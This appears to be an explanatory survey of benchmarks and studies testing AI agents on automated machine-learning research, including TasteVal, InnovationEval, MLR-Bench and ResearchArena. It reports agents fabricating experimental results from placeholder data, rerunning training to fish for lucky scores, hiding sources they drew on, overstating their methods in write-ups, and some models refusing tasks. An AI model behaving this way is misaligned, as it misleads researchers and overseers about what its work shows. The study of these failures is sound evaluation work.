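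### Later systems that run many ideas

In June 2026, the company Recursive reported a system that beat the previous best results on three benchmarks. According to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the system proposes and runs ideas along many lines of research, combines the promising ones, and checks improvements for reward hacking and random variation before accepting them.

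| Benchmark | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun, time to a loss of 3.28 | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| NanoChat, loss after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Speed of 235 GPU programs, where 1 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Recursive's system set a new nanoGPT record, beating the previous one by less than 3%. Five months earlier, the best solution from Si and colleagues had been about nine times slower than the human record. The results show that automated search can improve on heavily optimised programs, but not that it found the main ideas independently. On NanoChat, the system beat the previous best when it started from a very basic program, reaching 0.9344. Recursive cautions that the underlying models' training data may already have included many of the public techniques.

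*ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar loop to network designs, training data and training algorithms. It also tests a design on predicting how drugs interact with their targets.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) added several checks that the study by Si and colleagues lacked. Its agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Before each experiment, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change later. A monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially. The score is therefore more likely to reflect the idea the agent described.

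A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scores zero overall if it fails to improve the model on just one benchmark. For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases, which is better evidence of a real improvement than a score on the benchmarks the agents were optimising for.

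The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who contributed 30 ideas on seven of the behaviours. Chen and colleagues implemented and ran these ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could learn from each result, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, compared with about four human ideas per behaviour, so the agents had more chances to get a high score by luck.

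The agents' ideas were often alike. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known approach. In two further runs, the agents could test only ideas that a model judge considered novel enough. The winning methods from these runs scored at least as well as those from ordinary runs on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

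Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

A related project suggests that agents do better when they generate and test ideas together than in separate stages. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. In early tests, progress was much slower when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance than when the agents formed ideas while experimenting. The pooled ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work. Agents without a fixed list could change course after the first bad results.

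Wen and colleagues make a similar criticism of evolutionary search that uses only scores. If a run fails because its updates became too large, the search may abandon a good approach, while an agent that reads the training log can correct the setting and try again. They observed this during development and did not repeat the work at full scale. Small experiments also need a larger follow-up. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, within the range of random variation.

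Running every idea is still too expensive for many projects. In *AutoResearch* (2026), about 355 ideas passed the initial review, but the system ran only about 22 experiments, which validated about 14 ideas. The success rate among the experiments looks high, but it is weak evidence about the hundreds of ideas not yet tested. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a smaller effort that tested about ten ideas per starting paper to find one that worked. It also cites an earlier system that generated about 5,000 ideas and produced 21 real advances, or roughly one in 240.

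## Agents given one research problem and a compute budget

A single agent can also work on one research problem for hours or days. It proposes an idea, tests it, and uses the result to decide what to try next, until it runs out of computing time. Its score is the measured result of its best solution. Unlike a system that samples hundreds of ideas and runs them all, the agent must choose a few experiments to run, so its score depends on those choices as well as on its ideas.

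### Results from 2025 and early 2026

*MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave agents seven problems from machine learning competitions and measured how much of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry they closed. If the baseline scored 50 and the best human 70, for example, an agent that scored 55 would have closed 25% of the gap. The best agent, which ran on an experimental Gemini model, closed 9.3%. A language-model judge also rated how innovative the agents' methods were, but its ratings poorly predicted how well the methods performed.

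*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks from language model research, such as filtering training data and designing reward functions. Agents running on models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 did fairly well when the work was mostly coding, but struggled with fragile algorithms and with decisions that played out over many hours. The reported failures include impatience, poor use of computing resources and overreliance on templates. The agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results, so a test lasting an hour or two would have missed much of what they could do.

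Garikaparthi and colleagues built ResearchGym, released in February 2026, from five conference papers. They kept each paper's data, baselines and scoring code, removed the paper's own method, and asked an agent to beat the baselines. An agent running on GPT-5 managed this in one of 15 runs. It did once surpass the published method behind a task, so it could reach that level but not reliably. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap. (The software that runs InnovatorBench is also called ResearchGym, but it is a different system.)

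All of these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. TasteVal, from October 2026, shows recent progress better because it tests old and new models on the same tasks.

### How TasteVal separates choosing experiments from coding

TasteVal has eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret, but they published another that they didn't use. Its goal is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion, so that a small model learns to predict good text in nine languages. The pool is full of spam and cookie notices, and it contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu, compared with 1.47 billion of Chinese.

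A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share of the training text, with no filtering. The result won't be very good, but it provides a reference for judging whether a filter helps later. Each experiment goes through the same steps:

1. The model or person under test describes the experiment in words.
2. A monitor rejects the description if it is too vague to carry out, or if it specifies low-level details of the code.
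3. The coding agent, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them.
4. Another monitor checks that the report contains no research advice and no scores on the hidden test data.
5. The model or person under test reads the report, including a score on separate validation data, and chooses the next experiment.

A run can use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours of computing and can last up to 120 hours in total. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. The result is the hidden test score of the solution the model or person marked as official.

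The human comparison comes from 24 experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant literature for 4–16 hours beforehand. The experts had the same budgets and coding agent as the models, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

Separating the two roles could disadvantage models, since they never see the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. It did about equally well both ways, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs for roughly half the cost.

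### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier compares how much computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. They usually finish with different scores, so the comparison uses the lower of the two, *s*:

compute multiplier = (GPU hours the expert needs to reach *s*) / (GPU hours the model needs to reach *s*).

The model or expert with the lower final score counts as having used the full 40 hours. Suppose a weak baseline scores 0 and the expert finishes at 1. If a model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model finishes at 0.8, and the expert passed 0.8 after 10 hours, the weaker model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

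The performance multiplier compares only final scores, not time. It would be 1.5 for the stronger model and 0.8 for the weaker one.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and averaged the compute multipliers geometrically, so that a run at 4 and a run at 0.25 average to 1. They compared models far from the expert level with GPT-4 or Opus 5.0 instead of with experts, then converted the result, because a direct comparison with experts can't distinguish between very weak models. The table shows some of the results.

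| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
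| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The main ResearchGym result used GPT-5, which has a multiplier of 0.12, about one nineteenth of Opus 5.5's. The earlier results are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Among models in the standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks. Scoring every model on the other seven gives Opus 5.5 almost the same multiplier, 2.25.

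The comparison favours the experts by setting a model's average run against the best of about three expert attempts. But it also puts them at a disadvantage, because they had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor rejected about 5.6 of their descriptions per run, mostly because they were too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejected descriptions used no GPU time, but they may have broken the experts' concentration. An expert run cost about $9,100 on average, more than 30 times as much as a run by Opus 5.5.

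More thinking also seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, though the uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no improvement. In these runs, the model often predicted a result and wrote down what would make it stop an experiment early.

### Why one trend speeds up and the other doesn't

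Before December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months. Since then, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace.

Diminishing returns can explain how both trends come from the same runs. Early experiments often bring large gains, while later ones bring small gains for a lot of computing time. Suppose that each doubling of computing time adds the same number of points to a score:

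score = *a* + *b* ln(GPU hours).

If a model is always *d* points ahead of the expert, it reaches any given score with *e*^(*d*/*b*) times less computing time. Each further gain of a fixed number of points then multiplies the compute multiplier by the same factor. The published results roughly fit this pattern:

| | Time | Performance multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | 30 months | 0.22 to 0.70 | 0.03 to 0.28, about ninefold |
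| GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 | Under 11 months | 0.70 to 1.14 | 0.28 to 2.30, about eightfold |

The final score rose by 0.48 in the earlier period and 0.44 in the later one. The compute multiplier also rose by similar amounts in both, but the later rises took about a third of the time. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate gains more each year than the year before, so the performance multiplier can follow a single exponential trend while the compute multiplier speeds up. This account is rough because individual models depart from the pattern.

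The performance trend may also have changed without the test detecting it. The most likely date for a break was again December 2025, but a break that strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time (*p* = 0.12). Because each model's score is so uncertain, the lack of a significant break is weak evidence that progress was steady.

Reaching an expert's result in less than half the time is a large benefit for a company with many experiments waiting for GPUs. But someone who wants the best solution after 40 hours should expect an improvement of about 14% over the expert's score, not 130%.

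### Research taste or metric optimisation

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it tests only the last two abilities. It also supplies a fast, reliable score, so a model could do well by being good at raising that score, without having the judgement that researchers need when no such score exists.

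Jaffe and Sherburn raise much the same objection themselves. They attribute progress on the benchmark mainly to what they call shallow and moderate optimisation, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods. They had a model with web access sort 540 official solutions into four groups:

- *Tuned* solutions follow an existing recipe.
- *Composed* solutions combine published components in a new way.
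- *Modified* solutions change the structure of at least one component.
- *Invented* solutions contain a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the solutions was classified as invented, nor was any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. Composed solutions were the most common among runs with a multiplier above 0.5, and tuned ones among runs below that.

However, the experts invented nothing either, as 20% of their official solutions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The lack of inventions therefore doesn't show that models are less original than people on these tasks. It suggests that good combinations of known methods do well within a budget of 40 hours on one GPU, and that TasteVal provides little evidence about whether models or people would have better new ideas.

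In a further experiment on four of the tasks, models had no validation data or scoring code and were told only that a hidden score existed. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. Neither fall was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never tried this version, so they might have done worse as well. Both models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often found public data similar to its guess at the hidden test data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

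Other evidence also suggests that models are weaker when they have to decide what to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 research challenges in which agents have 12 hours with H100 GPUs and must develop their own experiments and metrics. All five models fell below the benchmark's target.

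TasteVal is good evidence of how efficiently agents experiment on a well-defined problem, but not of how well they choose problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend from TasteVal into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, the share of simulations in which improving research taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the abilities they measured.

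### Rediscovering a published training method

InnovationEval, by the research group Epoch AI, is a harder test of invention. It measures whether an agent can find a new method that improves results as much as one from a recent paper it has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The method from that recent paper is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is used for post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text.

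GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU hours, 75 times TasteVal's limit, and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide when to stop. The standard for judging their gains over the baseline was SDPO's published improvement.

Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's final result represented 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but Owen and Bye reduced this to 15% after two corrections:

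- Sol's method made training much slower. If one method takes twice as long per training step, comparing both after the same number of steps gives it twice the computing time. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar amounts of real time.
- Some of the apparent gain didn't come from the method. Sol had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave it more chances of a lucky result, and Owen and Bye counted only the part of the improvement that fell within the task.

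Even the remaining 15% seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Both models' write-ups barely mentioned the earlier work the models had drawn on and described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect. Anyone who read only the write-ups would have thought much better of the ideas than the experiments justified.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye report these models' results separately because the models didn't have to discover the method.

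| Model | What it knew about SDPO | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain after corrections |
| Fable 5 | Nothing | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently memorised details | Partly rebuilt SDPO and got the highest score, but didn't match the paper |
| Fable 5.1 | Apparently memorised details | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it after several poor results |
| Fable 5, in a separate test | Had the paper's text | Didn't match the paper |

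Astra had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but didn't mention it when presenting its method. Fable 5.1 claimed a different change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

Fable 5 couldn't reproduce the published gain even when it was given the right idea, so a lack of ideas can't be the only reason it failed in the main test.

InnovationEval covers only one paper so far, so the 15% result applies to SDPO and is not a general measure of AI research. SDPO was also a published success. Most human attempts to find a better training method probably fall short of that too, so matching SDPO is a higher standard than matching a typical researcher.

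InnovationEval's results are compatible with TasteVal's finding that some models beat experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the expert level on TasteVal too, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not evaluate the original Fable 5 because it refused most of their tasks. InnovationEval also starts from a strong baseline, while TasteVal's scores start from a deliberately weak one, so well-known techniques can produce larger gains on TasteVal.

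### Gains that come from repeating a run

Training the same model twice rarely produces exactly the same score, because the starting weights and the order of the data usually vary at random. An agent that repeats a run and reports only the best score can therefore appear to improve a method without changing it.

If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 50 about 2.2 points. If the baseline's score comes from a single run, an agent could rerun the baseline many times, submit the best result, and seem to have beaten it by that much. A larger compute budget makes the problem worse because it allows more repeats.

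In InnovationEval, both models recognised that their repeated runs would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the scores, while Sol didn't mention them in its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking but are unsure how much of it was deliberate.

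Hidden test data can help expose overfitting, but it can't show whether a good result came from a lucky training run. Bespoke Labs runs a 24-hour research benchmark in which agents can submit as often as they like. After each submission they see a validation score but never the hidden test score. If an agent has fitted its solution too closely to the validation data, the test score will tend to be lower than the validation score. But a lucky training run can produce a model that is better on all data, so its test score will be high too. That model is a valid solution if the task is to submit a good model, but it is poor evidence for the method, because the next person to use the method will probably get an average run.

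Testing the method requires repeating the training from new random starting points and reporting the average. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about a contest to train an image classifier quickly, gives scores based on 200 runs of each solution. Averaging 200 runs reduces the random error to about 7% of that in a single run. This is practical for a program that finishes quickly, but repeating a 40-GPU-hour training run 200 times would take 8,000 GPU hours, more than twice an agent's entire budget in InnovationEval.

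Repeating an experiment a few times would still help. In the TasteVal records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the most successful experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to build on an improvement that was due only to luck.

Random variation limits how well anyone can predict an experiment's result. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit for four TasteVal tasks by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. Even a perfect forecaster would be wrong by at least 21% of the usual change from one score to the next. Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an error of 61%, and the best models' errors are about halfway between the two.

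### Different ideas behind the same score

Two solutions can get the same score for very different reasons. In the image classifier contest, Claude Fable added new ideas to the strongest existing solution. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't do this, so they started from an older program. Most of their gains came from training for fewer epochs, or passes through the data. The older program made 10.5 passes, more than it needed, and every run by the two models cut this to between 9.0 and 9.75. This shortens training, but it is specific to that program and teaches researchers little about training classifiers in general.

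Vals AI's *RSI Index* includes a task that raises the same question for newer models. An agent has 24 hours to run experiments on one H100, with the goal of compressing a collection of data as much as possible. The software needed to unpack the data counts towards the total size, and the unpacked copy must match the original exactly, which makes the result hard to fake. The table shows the total size in bits per byte of original data, so lower is better.

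| | Bits per byte | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| NNCP, an existing compression program | 1.2435 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.2505 | $443 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3120 | $455 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.3476 | $113 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3560 | $274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3748 | $113 |

Fable 5.2 came within 0.6% of NNCP. The file size doesn't show whether it rebuilt a method it remembered, tuned a simpler one very well, or found something new. Opus 5.5, TasteVal's leading model, was about 5% behind Fable 5.2 here. TasteVal's published results include neither Fable 5.2 nor Gemini 4, so they can't show which model is now best at choosing experiments.

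A final score also doesn't reflect good ideas that an agent tried and dropped, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO. To find them, someone has to read the experiment records or have another executor try the abandoned ideas.

*MLS-Bench* (ICML 2026) reduces some of this ambiguity by limiting what an agent can change. In each of its 140 tasks, which span 12 areas of machine learning, the agent must improve one component of a system or algorithm and show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales. Limiting changes to one component makes it easier to attribute a gain to a particular idea, and testing in other settings makes a change tuned for one dataset less likely to pass. But the limit excludes some good ideas that require changing several components at once.

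Testing at larger scales quickly gets expensive. OpenRSI, an early-stage project, plans tasks in which agents improve the training of much larger models. Its three sample tasks would take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100 hours per run, or roughly 145 to 520 times the TasteVal limit. Few groups could afford the repeated runs needed to tell whether a better result came from the method or from chance.

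## Whole research projects judged by reviewers

Many research questions have no score for an agent to raise. One way to test agents on such questions is to have them carry out their own ideas and write up the results as papers for people or models to review. A reviewer who sees only the paper has to trust that the experiment took place as described.

### What an acceptance shows

For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three papers by their automated research system to an ICLR workshop on negative results and unexpected findings. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it afterwards, as they had agreed with the organisers. The other two scored too low for acceptance.

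The successful paper tests whether a training penalty helps neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty applies when the network's representation of its input changes a lot from one step to the next. It brought no significant improvement, which suited the workshop's theme. The system's original plan included machine translation and other language tasks, but the paper's experiments use only synthetic arithmetic problems.

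When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, which could make the results unreliable. They also found the paper's description of its method misleading. The penalty applied to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network, but a reader could easily think it applied to the hidden state, the network's running memory. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty as applying to the hidden state, and so recommended a somewhat different method from the one the system had run.

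People also chose which work the reviewers saw. The team picked three of about 40 ideas the system generated, ran each several times, and submitted the best paper from each. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, not how often it does. One success in three is compatible with a low success rate. Workshops like this one typically accept 60–80% of submissions, but even if each submitted paper had only a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in about 49% of the time.

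According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, the company's AI system Zochi later had a paper accepted into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading NLP conference. This venue was more selective, accepting 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about one in five (ACL, 2025). Intology describes Zochi as passing peer review independently, but Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped reply to reviewers.

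Kirgis and colleagues also object more generally that a developer can submit many generated papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 64% of the time. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a system's typical idea unless the developer also reports how many papers it submitted and how many it discarded first. Yamada and colleagues disclosed their three submissions and their selection steps, which makes their result easier to interpret than a bare announcement.

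Peer review is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A system that submits often enough can therefore get papers accepted by chance, without producing better research.

### Results that no experiment produced

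*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research topics from machine learning workshops. Language models wrote ideas for all of them. Claude Code, a coding agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran experiments on only ten, which the researchers chose as suitable. Two language models then scored the finished papers, with the code attached, from 1 to 10.

| Model that wrote the idea and the paper | Idea: overall score, 201 topics | Paper: novelty, 10 topics | Paper: soundness, 10 topics | Paper: overall score, 10 topics |
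|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.11 | 6.90 | 3.80 | 3.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.08 | 6.75 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.96 | 7.10 | 4.05 | 4.70 |

The ideas and papers cover different numbers of topics, and the judges used different criteria for each, so the difference between their overall scores isn't a reliable measure of the ideation-execution gap. Still, the papers scored reasonably well on novelty and very badly on soundness.

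The main reason was that the reported results in eight of the ten tasks came from synthetic or placeholder data. In one case, execution logs show that the experiment failed to run and the agent generated simulated results to fill the gap. Agents continued to do this even when instructed not to fabricate results. An invented result is not evidence for or against an idea, because the idea has not been tested.

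With only ten tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also dates from early 2025, so the figure is a poor estimate for current agents.

Ten experienced conference reviewers also assessed the papers. They relied mostly on the text. Some noticed numbers that made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling where 0.5 was expected. The model judges found more invented results by reading the code and logs. The model judges gave the papers an average soundness score of 3.73, compared with 4.42 from the human reviewers.

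However, the judges' overall scores are less dependable than their ability to find such problems. Chen and colleagues also ran the AI Scientist-v2 on the ten tasks, using o4-mini and one attempt per task. The Gemini judge gave the AI Scientist-v2 papers 5.0 and those from the benchmark's own agent 2.2. The Claude judge reversed the order, with scores of 3.5 and 5.7. The averages, 4.25 and 3.95, hide this disagreement. Almost all of the AI Scientist-v2 papers contained both fabricated results and methods that the code did not implement, according to the judges' reports and a check by human annotators.

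### The same papers with and without the code

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied newer agents and many more papers. Their test, ResearchArena, gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics, from operating systems to computer vision, with three attempts at each. Claude Code ran on the model Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on K2.5. With only short guidelines, each agent thought of an idea, planned and ran the experiments, and wrote the paper. The 117 resulting papers cost about $9 each.

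The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave an average of 5.59 to a sample of human papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to a sample that ICLR had rejected. Because the reviewer scored accepted and rejected papers almost equally, its scores are weak evidence that Claude Code's papers are about as good as the average human submission.

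All three agents then reviewed every paper, with access to the code, logs and results. Pairs of researchers on the team separately checked each paper against these records.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers with results or settings that don't match the records | 31% | 5% | 77% |
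| Papers with false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments depart from the plan or the text | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The fall in average scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the reviewers and the information they received changed. The second group could give only even-numbered scores and had instructions to reject papers whose numbers didn't match the records. Its reviewers also differed greatly in strictness. Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave them 5.7, a difference more than three times as large as any of the falls. A better test would have the same reviewer score each paper twice, first without the code and then with it.

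The individual cases are more convincing. Claude Code wrote a paper on the steps that compilers use to optimise programs and claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but the records support only 20. In a Kimi Code paper on adapting image models to new conditions, the program generated the "measurements" by adding random variation to numbers written into the code, and some analyses had no code or logs. Another Kimi Code paper, on private training of compressed models, scored 5.30 based on its manuscript, but all three reviewers who could see the files gave it 0.

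Access to the records didn't lower every score. The score for Claude Code's paper on how errors build up when matching database records rose from 3.90 to 5.33. Reviewers who can check an experiment may also recognise when the work is better than its write-up suggests.

An agent's paper reporting an experiment is weaker evidence than a run that somebody has inspected. The paper gives the agent's account, while the files can show whether the program ran, produced the reported numbers and implemented the proposed method. The last check matters most for judging an idea, because a program that implements a different method doesn't test the idea, even if its results are real. The agents' write-ups in InnovationEval also overstated what their methods contributed.

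Inspection can't fix a poor experiment, though. Codex rarely misreported its results, but 41% of its papers had too little evidence, often because it tested one model on one small dataset and called the work a pilot study. More powerful hardware didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex eight H100s and repeated the eight topics that need GPUs, its average score with code and logs fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

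Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a leading conference. They did not check the files behind human papers in the same way, so the study can't show how much more often these faults occur in the agents' work. The agents also missed relevant earlier research. One paper's data-cleaning method closely resembled an existing one, ShapleyPipe, but the paper didn't cite ShapleyPipe or compare the two methods.

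### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues looked for reviewers who would know more about the research question than ordinary conference reviewers do. In their "shadow evaluation", researchers grade an agent's attempt to answer the central question of their own unpublished paper. The team tried this with two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, treating each trait as a direction in a shared space. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a change in the data makes the model less accurate, but not when the change is harmless.

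An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit and GPU time for each question. The original researchers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. They gave the personality paper 3 out of 4 for originality and 2 for quality, and the TabPFN paper 2 for originality and 1 for quality.

The agents' first ideas were not the main problem. Both graders found them reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then judged these ideas on too little evidence:

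- In the personality project, the agent planned to spend 36–48 hours exploring three methods. It settled on the first after some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. It worked with five hand-picked traits and small sets of training text, partly written by hand. A later test against a rival method with the same training budget overturned its main claim.
- In the TabPFN project, the agent tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours. It never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist if it relied on the model's internal signals.

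Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed signals can't show that every signal would fail. But Nguyen also wrote that the signals the agent had tried don't work in practice either. So the agent was probably right to reject those ideas but generalized too far from them.

An idea can look much better on synthetic data than in real use. The agent had made most of its test cases by artificially altering datasets. On these cases, the detector it finally recommended, which used only the model's predictions, scored 0.76 at telling harmful changes from harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On data that had changed naturally, the detector scored 0.60.

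Automated reviews of the agents' drafts raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

In these runs, the hard parts seem to have been designing a test that could show whether an idea was right and finding a new idea when the first ones failed. Most models in the guessing game by Gao and colleagues also stopped making progress early.

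These agents reported their results honestly, unlike many in MLR-Bench and ResearchArena, but their papers still failed. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent an experiment. In five cases a helper agent misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check the helpers' work, caught each error.

The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software to check whether the scaffold was the problem. This agent did use a dataset that had changed naturally, but again its experiments were too small and it made no new contribution. It spent its model credit in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

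### Two questions and reviewers who knew the answer

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators how likely the agents were to earn at least a weak acceptance, and the median answer was 30%. If each paper did have a 30% chance, both would be rejected about half the time. The repeat run reused one of the questions, so it is better evidence of whether the failures depend on the model and scaffold than of how agents would do on other topics.

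The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. One of them, David Africa, wrote in a side note that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The criticism may be fair, but it also shows how a grader could mark down a different approach to the same question. Africa and Nguyen also co-authored the evaluation.

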